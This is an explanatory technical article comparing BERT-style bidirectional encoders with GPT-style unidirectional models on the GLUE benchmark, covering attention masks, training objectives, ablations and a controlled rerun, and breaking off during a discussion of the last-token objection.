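# Why bidirectional encoders outperform unidirectional language models on language-understanding benchmarks

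## Bidirectional and unidirectional models, and how GLUE tests them

Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT are families of neural language models that first appeared in 2018. Both learn from large amounts of unlabelled text and then receive further training on a particular task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. BERT is a bidirectional encoder, which means that it can use the words before and after a given word to process it. GPT can use only the word itself and earlier ones, so it is called a unidirectional, causal or decoder-only model. On GLUE, a 2018 collection of nine tests of English language understanding, BERT-style models score higher than GPT-style models of similar size, and researchers disagree about why.

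GPT-style models generate text easily, and most later development went into them, but bidirectional encoders remain common in classification and search. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports 90 million downloads of the smaller BERT model in March 2025.

### Tokens, layers and attention

Both families are transformers, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and splits a rarer word such as "flightless" into two, "flight" and "less". The network turns each token into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the smaller BERT and in the first GPT) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

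These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in both of those models. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, followed by a small feed-forward network, which transforms each position's vector separately. A token's vector can therefore get information about other tokens only through attention. The vector that a layer produces for a token is the token's representation at that layer.

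In the attention step, the layer computes three vectors for each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $i$, it compares the query of $i$ with the key of every token $j$, converts the results into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k} + m_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k} + m_{il})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j$$

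Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The attention mask $m_{ij}$ is 0 if token $i$ may attend to token $j$ and minus infinity if it may not. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, a forbidden token gets a weight of zero. Each layer runs several copies of this calculation in parallel, with different learned queries, keys and values, and combines the results.

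### The two attention masks

Take the sentence "my dog is hairy", an example from Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, and treat each word as one token. Write 1 where attention is permitted and 0 where it is not, with a row for each token doing the attending and a column for each token it might attend to, both in sentence order:

$$\text{bidirectional: }\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{unidirectional: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

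For four tokens, the bidirectional mask allows 16 pairs and the unidirectional mask allows 10. For $n$ tokens the counts are $n^2$ and $n(n+1)/2$, so in a long text the unidirectional mask blocks almost half of all pairs.

Adding more layers to a unidirectional model does not give a token access to later tokens, because the mask in every layer only lets information stay in place or move from earlier tokens to later ones. A GPT-style model therefore computes the same vector for "dog" in "my dog is hairy" as in "my dog is asleep" at every layer, whereas in BERT the two vectors can differ from the first layer on.

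Other masks fall between these two. *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (Artetxe, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole range with one rule, under which token $i$ may attend to token $j$ if and only if $j \leq \max(i, n_{\text{bidir}})$. Setting $n_{\text{bidir}}$ to 0 gives the unidirectional mask, and setting it to the length of the text gives the bidirectional one. With $n_{\text{bidir}} = 2$, the first two tokens of the example can attend to each other, and each later token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, which permits 11 pairs. Models trained this way are called prefix language models.

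The mask contains no learned weights, so a researcher can run or fine-tune a model with a different mask from the one used in pretraining without adding or removing any weights. However, the pretrained weights may not work well under the new mask.

### The two training objectives

Pretraining needs a task that requires no human labels. GPT uses causal language modelling (CLM), which means predicting each token from the tokens before it. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss that training minimises is

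$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLM}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

BERT uses masked language modelling (MLM): hide some tokens at random and predict them from everything left visible. In the notation of Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, if $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of hidden positions and $\mathbf{x}_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the text with those positions blanked out, the loss is

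$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \log p(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}_{\mathcal{M}})$$

Both losses punish low probability on the right answer. If a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.25 where "dog" is correct, that position adds $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$ to the loss, and a probability of 1 would add nothing. What differs is the set of questions that each objective makes out of the same sentence:

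| Objective | What the prediction can use | Target |
|---|---|---|
| CLM | (start of text) | my |
| CLM | my | dog |
| CLM | my dog | is |
| CLM | my dog is | hairy |
| MLM, with "dog" hidden | my ___ is hairy | dog |

CLM makes a target of every token, whereas BERT's version of MLM selects only 15% of them.

BERT hides tokens behind a special marker that never occurs in the later task, so a model trained only on marked positions would receive a different kind of input after pretraining. To soften this mismatch, Devlin and colleagues replaced 80% of the selected tokens with the marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. In the input "my dog is apple", for example, the target for "apple" might be "hairy". Any ordinary-looking token could be a target, which encourages the network to maintain a useful representation at every position. BERT is also pretrained to predict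 whether one stretch of text followed another in the source document.

Next-token prediction needs the unidirectional mask because, with the bidirectional one, the network could copy the answer from its input. MLM removes the answer from the input, so it can use the bidirectional mask and usually does. But it can also be trained with the unidirectional mask, as Artetxe and colleagues did.

### Fine-tuning and pooling

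Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. Devlin and colleagues add a matrix $W$ with one row per possible label and compute the label probabilities as $\text{softmax}(cW^T)$, where the vector $c$ represents the whole text. With three labels and vectors of 768 numbers, $W$ adds 2,304 weights to the 110 million already in the smaller BERT. Training then adjusts both the new weights and the pretrained ones. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced GPT in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They fine-tune it in much the same way, but also keep training on the CLM loss, at half the weight of the task loss.

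The model produces one vector per token, so something has to turn many vectors into the single vector $c$. This step is pooling, and the sensible choice depends on the mask. BERT's input always begins with a special classification marker, and $c$ is the final-layer vector at that first position. The marker can attend to the entire text, and since it represents no word of its own, fine-tuning is free to make a summary of it. (Before fine-tuning it is not a good one, as Devlin and colleagues caution in a footnote.)

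The first token in a unidirectional model attends only to itself, so a fixed opening marker would have the same vector whatever text followed it and would be useless for representing that text. Only the last token can attend to everything, so Radford and colleagues place an end marker after the text and use the model's output at that marker.

A third option is the mean of all the token vectors. This suits a bidirectional mask because every vector can reflect the full text. With a unidirectional mask, the mean includes vectors computed from only part of the text. In the four-word example, the vector for "my" is computed from one token and the vector for "dog" from two. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues use the mean for whole-text classification, but they fine-tune every model with the bidirectional mask, including those pretrained with CLM.

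Many GLUE tasks use pairs of sentences, which both BERT and GPT join into one sequence with a separator between them. In BERT, tokens in each sentence can attend to the other, but GPT's mask only lets the second sentence attend to the first, so the order matters. When a task has no natural order, such as judging whether two sentences are similar, Radford and colleagues run the pair through the model in both orders and add the two resulting vectors.

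### The GLUE tasks

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled the *GLUE* benchmark from existing datasets. Two tasks involve classifying a single sentence, six involve classifying a pair of sentences, and one involves scoring how similar two sentences are.

| Task | Question | Training examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
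| SST-2 | Is this film-review sentence positive or negative? | 67,000 | accuracy |
| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | Do these two Quora questions mean the same? | 364,000 | accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | accuracy |
| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | 105,000 | accuracy |
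| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | 2,500 | accuracy |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow when a noun replaces its pronoun? | 634 | accuracy |
| STS-B | How similar are these sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |

F1 combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that it finds. One STS-B correlation measures how closely the predicted scores follow the human scores, and the other measures how closely their rank orders agree.

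CoLA takes its sentences from the linguistics literature. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) illustrates the task with "What did Betsy paint a picture of?", which is acceptable, and "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?", which is not. About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, so a program that always answered "acceptable" would be about 70% accurate. GLUE instead scores CoLA with the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and averages 0 for answers unrelated to the truth, however uneven the classes are. The score is multiplied by 100 in GLUE tables. Five linguistics PhD students who judged 200 of the sentences averaged 0.697, so a CoLA score in the 60s is much better than it looks next to accuracies in the 90s on other tasks.

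MNLI is much larger, with 433,000 pairs in the full corpus, drawn from ten genres of speech and writing (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*). In GLUE's small diagnostic set, which uses the same three labels, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying". If the two sentences are swapped, the label becomes neutral, since someone who has only seen hummingbirds in flight has still seen them. MNLI results often come as two numbers, one for "matched" test pairs, which come from the same sources as the training data, and one for "mismatched" pairs, which come from sources absent from it (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017).

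RTE is a similar task with two labels, entailment or not entailment, and less than a hundredth as much training data. In one RTE pair, reproduced in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the text reports that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The hypothesis, "Christopher Reeve had an accident," is true, but the correct label is "not entailment" because the text gives no grounds for it.

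The GLUE score is the average of the task scores, where a task with two metrics is scored by their average. Every task counts equally, so the 146 test examples of WNLI weigh as much as the 391,000 of QQP, and a gain of nine points on CoLA alone raises the average by one. When BERT appeared, every trained system submitted to GLUE had scored lower on WNLI than always guessing the more common answer would. Devlin and colleagues leave WNLI out of their average, which is why the larger BERT averages 82.1 in their paper and 80.5 on the official leaderboard. Later studies often use only some of the tasks, or score models on the development sets, whose labels are public. Artetxe and colleagues do both. Averages from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, and differences between models within one paper are safer to use.

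By July 2019 the best system had scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the estimated human score of 87.1, and SuperGLUE followed with eight harder tasks, including RTE. SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), often appears beside GLUE. A model must mark the stretch of a passage that answers each question, so the task depends on the vector at every token instead of on one pooled vector. Researchers still use GLUE to compare encoders, including those that Weller and colleagues released in 2025.

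### Three meanings of "bidirectional"

The word "bidirectional" can refer to three separate choices, and BERT and GPT differ in all of them:

| Choice | BERT | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask in pretraining | bidirectional | unidirectional |
| Training objective | MLM, with context from both sides | CLM, with context from the left |
| Attention mask in fine-tuning | bidirectional | unidirectional |

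A training objective can use the text on both sides of a hidden word even when the attention mask is unidirectional. Artetxe and colleagues do this by moving each hidden token to the end of the text while keeping the label of its original position. For example, "my dog is hairy" becomes "my is hairy ___", with the blank labelled as the second position. Under a unidirectional mask, the blank can attend to all three words, so the model predicts "dog" using context from both sides. The attention is still unidirectional, because "my" cannot attend to "is".

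The mask used in fine-tuning is also a separate choice. Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of BERT for comparison and kept it left-to-right in fine-tuning, because removing the restriction at that stage made the results worse. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues remove it for all their CLM-pretrained models, while Artetxe and colleagues fine-tune each of their models with and without it. The three papers' comparisons of "unidirectional" and "bidirectional" pretraining are therefore not equivalent.

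Three choices with two options each give eight combinations, but six are workable because next-token prediction can't be used with a bidirectional mask in pretraining. BERT and GPT are only two of the six. Even the paired models that Weller and colleagues built, which share their data, size and training recipe, differ in both pretraining mask and objective. If the bidirectional model in a pair scores higher on GLUE, it is therefore unclear which of the two differences caused the higher score.

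## The gap of 2018 and what remains of it under equal conditions

### The original scores

Devlin and colleagues made BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, the same size as GPT so that readers could compare the two. The table lists both models' scores on the GLUE test sets, ordered from the task with the least training data to the one with the most. The MRPC and QQP scores are F1, the STS-B score is the Spearman correlation, and the MNLI score is for the matched test set.

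| Task | BERT-base | GPT | BERT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 66.4 | 56.0 | 10.4 |
| MRPC | 88.9 | 82.3 | 6.6 |
| STS-B | 85.8 | 80.0 | 5.8 |
| CoLA | 52.1 | 45.4 | 6.7 |
| SST-2 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 2.2 |
| QNLI | 90.5 | 87.4 | 3.1 |
| QQP | 71.2 | 70.3 | 0.9 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 82.1 | 2.5 |
| Average | 79.1 | 74.4 | 4.8 (before rounding) |

Devlin and colleagues print slightly higher averages, 79.6 and 75.1, because they count MNLI's two test sets as separate scores.

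BERT leads on every task, but the four tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples (RTE, MRPC, STS-B and CoLA) account for 77% of the total lead, and RTE alone accounts for 27%. GPT did unusually badly on RTE. Radford and colleagues found that the same network scored 53.8 on RTE without pretraining, so pretraining added only about two points. They also noted that an older system, trained on several tasks at once, had reached 61.7. Some of BERT's ten-point lead on RTE may therefore come from a weakness of this one GPT model rather than of unidirectional models in general.

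### What else differed

BERT and GPT have different attention masks and training objectives, but they also differ in several ways that have nothing to do with direction:

| | GPT | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | BooksCorpus (800 million words) | BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia (3.3 billion words) |
| Tokenizer | byte-pair encoding, 40,000 merges | WordPiece, 30,000 tokens |
| Sequences per training step | 64 | 256 |
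| Next-sentence prediction | no | yes |
| Separator and classification markers | new in fine-tuning | part of pretraining |
| Loss in fine-tuning | task loss plus half the CLM loss | task loss |
| Learning rate in fine-tuning | one value for most tasks | best of four for each task |

BERT was pretrained on about four times as much text as GPT, and the additional text may have been especially useful. It came from Wikipedia, which is also the source of QNLI's sentences. GPT was pretrained only on BooksCorpus, which consists of unpublished books in genres such as fantasy and romance.

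BERT probably used more computation too. Both models trained for a million steps, and Devlin and colleagues report that each step covered 128,000 words for BERT and 32,000 for GPT. Those figures overstate the difference, because BERT's sequences were 128 tokens long, instead of 512, for 90% of its steps. If every step still contained 256 sequences, BERT processed about 43 billion tokens in total and GPT about 33 billion.

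Fine-tuning choices can matter as much as either of these. When Radford and colleagues dropped the CLM loss from fine-tuning, GPT's score rose from 82.3 to 84.9 on MRPC and from 45.4 to 47.9 on CoLA, but fell on QNLI and some other tasks. Using whichever setting worked better on each task would have raised GPT's average in that experiment from 74.7 to 75.5. (Choosing by test score would be cheating, but a development set could guide the same choice, as it guided the choice of BERT's learning rates.)

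### The ablation in the BERT paper

Devlin and colleagues list most of these differences themselves. They argue that bidirectionality and BERT's two pretraining tasks nevertheless account for most of the improvement, and they support this with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to measure what each part contributes. They pretrained variants of BERT-base on the same data with the same settings and scored them on development sets:

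| Model | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| BERT-base without next-sentence prediction | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left-to-right, without next-sentence prediction | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| The same left-to-right model with a BiLSTM | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

The left-to-right model uses CLM and the unidirectional mask, like GPT. It is trained without next-sentence prediction, so the fair comparison is with the version of BERT that also lacks it. It scores lower than that version on all five tasks, by 1.8 points on MNLI, 0.6 on QNLI, 9.0 on MRPC, 0.5 on SST-2 and 10.1 on SQuAD.

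On QNLI, the full BERT-base leads the left-to-right model by 4.1 points, but 3.5 of those points disappear when BERT-base is trained without next-sentence prediction. Only the remaining 0.6 can come from the mask and the MLM objective.

MRPC accounts for most of the average gap. The left-to-right model is 3.0 points behind on average across the four GLUE tasks, but only 1.0 behind without MRPC. MRPC is also one of the less reliable tasks. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT repeatedly, varying only the starting weights of the new classifier and the order of the training examples. On MRPC, RTE and CoLA, some runs failed, scoring about the same as always guessing the most common label. Devlin and colleagues do not report how many runs produced the MRPC score of 77.5, so a poor run could account for part of the nine-point drop.

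MNLI results are more reliable because the task has so much training data, and they count against the explanation that BERT outperformed GPT because it had more pretraining text. The left-to-right model in the ablation had four times as much pretraining text as GPT, yet its development-set score of 82.1 equals GPT's test-set score. Comparing across the two sets is reasonable because BERT-base scores almost the same on both (84.4 and 84.6). The additional text seems to have done little for a left-to-right model on this task.

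In the last row of the table, Devlin and colleagues tried to improve the left-to-right model by adding a BiLSTM on top. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time, and a BiLSTM runs one LSTM in each direction and joins their outputs. The added layer let each token's final vector reflect later text, but it was trained only during fine-tuning. It recovered 7.1 of the 10.1 points lost on SQuAD, which depends on every token's vector. It left MNLI unchanged and made the other three GLUE tasks slightly worse. Evidently, a bidirectional layer trained only on a task's labelled examples does not replace whatever BERT gains in pretraining.

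### The case for other factors

Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023), in *On "Scientific Debt" in NLP*, argue that much of the credit given to BERT's bidirectional objective belongs to other factors. They liken the usual comparisons between pretrained models to a trial in which some patients take drug A ten times a day and others take drug B twice a day. If the patients on drug A do better, either the drug or the dose could be the reason. New language models often combine a new objective with more data, more computation and better tuning, and the objective tends to get the credit for the improvement.

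The ablation does not fully answer this criticism. Devlin and colleagues gave the left-to-right model BERT's settings, but a learning rate that suits MLM may not suit CLM. Tuning each model with equal effort would better ensure a fair comparison.

Comparing BERT with ELMo, another system from 2018, supports the sceptical case more strongly than comparing it with GPT. ELMo runs one LSTM language model left to right and another right to left, then passes their vectors to a separate network for each task. The ELMo system in the BERT paper averages 70.3 on the same eight scores, 8.8 points below BERT-base. ELMo also had less pretraining data, used LSTMs instead of a transformer, and kept its pretrained weights fixed when learning a task, so the gap doesn't prove that joining two one-way models is much worse than attending in both directions at every layer. GPT had already introduced a pretrained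 transformer with fine-tuning of the whole network, so if those two changes explain most of the 8.8 points, BERT's new objective explains little of the gap.

### The rerun under equal conditions

To test this, Nityasya and colleagues pretrained BERT-style, GPT-style and ELMo-style models again with the same code. Each model was a transformer the size of BERT-base and used BERT's tokenizer. All were trained on the 3.3 billion words of BooksCorpus and Wikipedia for a million steps, in batches of 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens, without next-sentence prediction. The attention mask and the training objective changed together, as in the original comparison.

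They tuned the learning rates of each model separately and used a similar amount of computation for each. For every GLUE task they tried seven fine-tuning learning rates, two batch sizes and three random seeds, for a total of 42 runs per model and task. They submitted the run that did best on the development set. The BERT and right-to-left models used the first token's vector to represent the text, and the left-to-right model used the last token's. In total, pretraining took 8,700 GPU hours and fine-tuning another 1,100.

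The ELMo variant combines a left-to-right and a right-to-left transformer. Each computes its own probability for a label $y$ given the text $\mathbf{x}$, and the prediction is the mean of the two:

$$p(y \mid \mathbf{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{\text{L2R}}(y \mid \mathbf{x}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{\text{R2L}}(y \mid \mathbf{x})$$

Fine-tuning adjusts both networks together to minimise $-\log p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ for the correct label. Suppose one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2. Their mean is 0.55, which gives a loss of 0.60, whereas the two networks' separate losses would average 0.86. Joint training therefore gives a lower loss when one network is right and the other is wrong.

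Nityasya and colleagues also tried a simpler method, an ensemble, which fine-tunes two networks independently and combines only their predictions. One ensemble had a network for each direction. As a control, the other had two left-to-right networks with different random seeds. These are the GLUE test scores, with L2R for left-to-right and R2L for right-to-left:

| Task | BERT | L2R | R2L | ELMo variant | Ensemble, L2R + R2L | Ensemble, L2R + L2R |
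|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 61.0 | 62.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 | 62.4 | 63.1 |
| MRPC | 89.0 | 84.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| STS-B | 84.4 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| CoLA | 50.8 | 41.6 | 42.5 | 46.8 | 45.1 | 42.4 |
| SST-2 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| QNLI | 90.5 | 86.6 | 88.3 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 87.8 |
| QQP | 71.0 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 70.0 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 87.4 | 82.0 | 83.6 | 83.7 | 83.5 |
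| Average | 78.0 | 75.4 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.6 |

The comparison with ELMo strongly supports the sceptical position. Under equal conditions, BERT's lead shrinks from 8.8 points to 1.2, which Nityasya and colleagues attribute to the transformer, the larger dataset and whole-model fine-tuning. No token in the ELMo variant attends in both directions, yet on the four tasks with the most training data (MNLI, QQP, QNLI and SST-2) it is only 0.4 points behind BERT on average. Nearly all of the remaining deficit is on CoLA, MRPC and STS-B.

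However, the ELMo variant needs two pretrained networks, so it has about twice as many weights as BERT and takes about twice as much compute to pretrain. Devlin and colleagues raised this objection to such models in 2018. BERT still scores higher with half the resources. The control ensemble of two left-to-right models averages 75.6, while the ensemble with one model in each direction averages 76.3, so using both directions adds about 0.7 points beyond the benefit of a second network.

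For single unidirectional models, Nityasya and colleagues report a gap of 2.6 points between BERT and the left-to-right model, compared with more than 4 in the original results. They attribute the narrowing to the smaller dataset GPT had trained on, but this conclusion depends partly on one very odd number in the table.

### A doubtful MNLI score

The left-to-right model's MNLI accuracy is listed as 87.4. That is 2.9 points above the BERT rerun and would also beat the original BERT-large, which scored 86.7 with three times as many weights. Nityasya and colleagues do not comment on the figure, and their version in the ACL conference proceedings has the same entry.

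Their appendix contains validation results for these models, but only as a bar chart without printed values, and the accompanying text says just that the results broadly follow the same trend. The other printed scores give a more exact check, and they all point to a lower number:

- After 200,000 steps, the left-to-right model scored 80.3 on MNLI. Reaching 87.4 would mean a gain of 7.1 points from further training, while BERT gained 3.6 and the right-to-left model 1.4.
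- The ensemble of two left-to-right models scored 83.5. If one left-to-right model had really scored 87.4, adding another would have cost almost four points.
- The right-to-left model scored 82.0, and the ensemble with one model of each direction scored 83.7.
- The left-to-right model in the BERT paper, with the same size and data, scored 82.1.

The 87.4 is most likely a misprint for something like 82.4, which differs by a single digit. The error also affects the average, because the printed 75.4 is the mean of the eight scores with 87.4 included. With 82.4 instead, the left-to-right average falls to 74.8 and BERT's lead grows from 2.6 points to 3.3. Any value from 82 to 83 gives a lead of 3.2 or 3.3 points.

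The correction also nearly eliminates the left-to-right model's advantage over the right-to-left one (74.8 against 74.6). The control ensemble looks more useful, because it now improves on a single left-to-right model by about 0.8 points instead of 0.2. Nityasya and colleagues had concluded that combining two models of the same direction helps little.

### Where the gap narrowed

Even after this correction, BERT's average lead is smaller than the 4.8 points of 2018. Comparing the leads task by task shows where the change comes from:

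| Task | BERT's lead over GPT, 2018 | BERT's lead over L2R, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| STS-B | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| MRPC | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| QNLI | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| QQP | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| SST-2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| MNLI | 2.5 | −2.9 as printed, 2.1 with 82.4 |
| RTE | 10.4 | −1.9 |

RTE accounts for all of the change in BERT's average lead between the original results and the rerun. Without RTE, and with MNLI taken as 82.4, BERT leads by an average of 4.0 points in both. Giving the two models the same data, tokenizer and tuning budget made no difference to the average gap on those seven tasks.

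On RTE, the left-to-right model scored 6.9 points more than GPT had, and the BERT rerun scored 5.4 points less than the original BERT. More varied training text may have helped the left-to-right model, and the BERT rerun may have scored lower without next-sentence prediction, which also involves judging a pair of texts. The differences could also be due to chance. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained 25 copies of BERT-base with different random seeds and compared their answers after fine-tuning. Pairs of copies agreed on more than 90% of ordinary test examples in the GLUE tasks, except on RTE. A reversal on that one task is therefore weak evidence that unequal conditions caused the whole gap.

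The sceptical explanation accounts for most of BERT's lead over ELMo but much less of its lead over GPT, because GPT already used the transformer and whole-model fine-tuning. Apart from direction, GPT differed from BERT mainly in its data and tuning.

A sceptic could reasonably object that the equal conditions were mostly BERT's. The left-to-right rerun scored lower than the original GPT on CoLA, QNLI, QQP and STS-B, despite its larger dataset. Nityasya and colleagues do not mention using two of GPT's techniques, running similarity pairs through the model in both orders and keeping the CLM loss in fine-tuning. The left-to-right model might have come closer with a recipe designed for it. But the BERT rerun also fell short of its original. With RTE excluded and 82.4 again used for MNLI, both reruns average about half a point less than the 2018 models.

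### After 200,000 steps

Nityasya and colleagues also compared models with only a fifth of the training:

| Model | Average after 200,000 steps | Average after 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.8 | 78.0 |
| L2R | 74.3 | 75.4 (74.8 with the MNLI correction) |
| R2L | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| Ensemble, L2R + R2L | 75.9 | 76.3 |

At this stage, BERT leads the left-to-right model by only half a point and trails the two-direction ensemble by 1.1 points. Nityasya and colleagues attribute this to MLM having fewer targets per batch. They conclude that the best method for a large training budget may not be the best for a small one.

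RTE again makes the models look more alike than they are on the other tasks, because the left-to-right model leads by 3.7 points there. Without RTE, BERT is a full point ahead. On MNLI, BERT already leads by 80.9 to 80.3. This fits Devlin and colleagues' earlier finding that MLM overtook left-to-right training on MNLI accuracy almost immediately during pretraining.

Between 200,000 and a million steps, BERT's average rises by more than three points, while the left-to-right model gains about one point as printed, or half a point with the correction. The two diverge most on CoLA, where BERT improves from 43.8 to 50.8 and the left-to-right model falls from 43.5 to 41.6. Fine-tuning sometimes fails on CoLA, so the size of that divergence is uncertain, but BERT's lead also grows on MRPC, STS-B, QNLI and QQP. At least for models of this size, the gap seems to depend heavily on how long they train.

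### What the rerun leaves open

The rerun used three random seeds for fine-tuning, but Nityasya and colleagues give no spread of scores across repeated pretraining. Their error bars are small for most tasks but don't measure how much a second pretraining run would change the result. Sellam and colleagues point out that a finding about one pretrained model may not hold for the method that produced it. The original BERT did better on QQP than all 25 of their copies and worse on SQuAD, and they could not reproduce it exactly with either one or two million training steps. They attribute the discrepancies to some mixture of chance and differences in training setup. A gap of three or four points on GLUE could therefore be somewhat larger or smaller in another pair of runs, and differences of about a point, such as BERT's lead over the ELMo variant, are less certain.

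The rerun used only English text and networks with about 110 million weights each. Nityasya and colleagues think it "rather likely" that the gaps would change under other experimental settings. They did not test later encoders trained on more data, and they did not train beyond a million steps, although BERT's lead grew between their two measurements. Controlled comparisons from 2025 cover larger models and longer training.

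## The explanation from context on both sides of each word

With equal data and tuning, BERT still leads a single left-to-right model by about three points on GLUE. The oldest explanation comes from Devlin and colleagues. A word's meaning often depends on what comes after it, so they argue that a token's vector should depend jointly on the text to its left and right at every layer. They offer this as an intuition, writing that it is "reasonable to believe" that such a model is strictly more powerful than a left-to-right model, or than two one-way models that join their vectors only at the end.

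### Joint context at every layer

Compare "The bank was steep" with "The bank was closed". The last word suggests a riverside in one sentence and probably a financial institution in the other. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The input vector $h_i^{(0)}$ encodes only the token and its position. A layer $F_\ell$ then updates each vector as follows:

$$\text{unidirectional: } h_i^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_i^{(\ell-1)};\, h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

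$$\text{bidirectional: } h_i^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_i^{(\ell-1)};\, h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_n^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

As with "dog" in "my dog is hairy", the unidirectional model computes the same vector for "bank" in both sentences at every layer. It also does this for "The" and "was", so only the last vector differs between the sentences. A bidirectional encoder can give "bank" a different vector in each sentence, although training is not guaranteed to make the difference useful.

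ELMo's vector for "bank" also differs between the two sentences, because one of its two networks works from right to left. Devlin and colleagues object that the two directions never interact inside the pretrained model. Take four sentences of the form "They accepted/rejected the plan to keep/close the school", and suppose that a classifier must predict from the vector for "plan" whether the school will stay open. The left-to-right half of that vector can reflect "accepted" or "rejected", and the right-to-left half can reflect "keep" or "close". A linear classifier on the joined vector computes a sum $a + b$, where $a$ depends only on the first verb and $b$ only on the second. To get all four cases right, it needs

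$$a_{\text{accepted}} + b_{\text{keep}} > 0, \qquad a_{\text{rejected}} + b_{\text{close}} > 0,$$
$$a_{\text{accepted}} + b_{\text{close}} < 0, \qquad a_{\text{rejected}} + b_{\text{keep}} < 0.$$

The inequalities in each line add up to the same total, which would have to be both positive and negative, so no such classifier exists. A bidirectional layer can solve the problem by bringing both verbs into the vector for "plan" and combining them in its feed-forward step. ELMo needs an additional network to learn the combination from the task's labelled examples.

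Devlin and colleagues also object that, in question answering, a right-to-left model would have to process the passage without the question, because the question comes before the passage in BERT's input.

However, the example with "plan" concerns only one token's vector. The left-to-right network's vector for "school" can depend on both verbs, and so can the right-to-left network's vector for "They". If a task needs only one label for the whole text, each one-way network already has a vector that can depend on every word. This may be why the two-direction ELMo variant came so close to BERT on the larger GLUE tasks.

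### A premise followed by a hypothesis

In an MNLI example the premise comes first, so in a unidirectional model no premise vector can depend on the hypothesis. Suppose the premise is "A man in a red coat is feeding two dogs in the park". The important word is "park" for the hypothesis "The man is outdoors" and "two" for the hypothesis "The man has three dogs with him". A unidirectional model computes the same 13 premise vectors in both cases, so they must contain the information that any hypothesis might require. A bidirectional encoder can compute different premise vectors for each hypothesis and emphasise the relevant detail.

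Before BERT, systems for sentence pairs commonly encoded the two texts separately and then let each attend to the other. Devlin and colleagues point out that BERT does both at once, because its attention covers the joined pair. For a 13-word premise and the four-word hypothesis "The man is outdoors", the bidirectional mask allows 104 connections between the sentences, while the unidirectional mask allows only the 52 from the hypothesis back to the premise.

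### The last-token objection

One objection to this explanation is that a unidirectional model has access to everything it needs to label a whole text. GPT classifies a text from its last token, which can attend to all the earlier ones. If the text ends with "steep", for example, that token can attend to "bank", even though the mask keeps the intermediate vectors for "bank" from using "steep".

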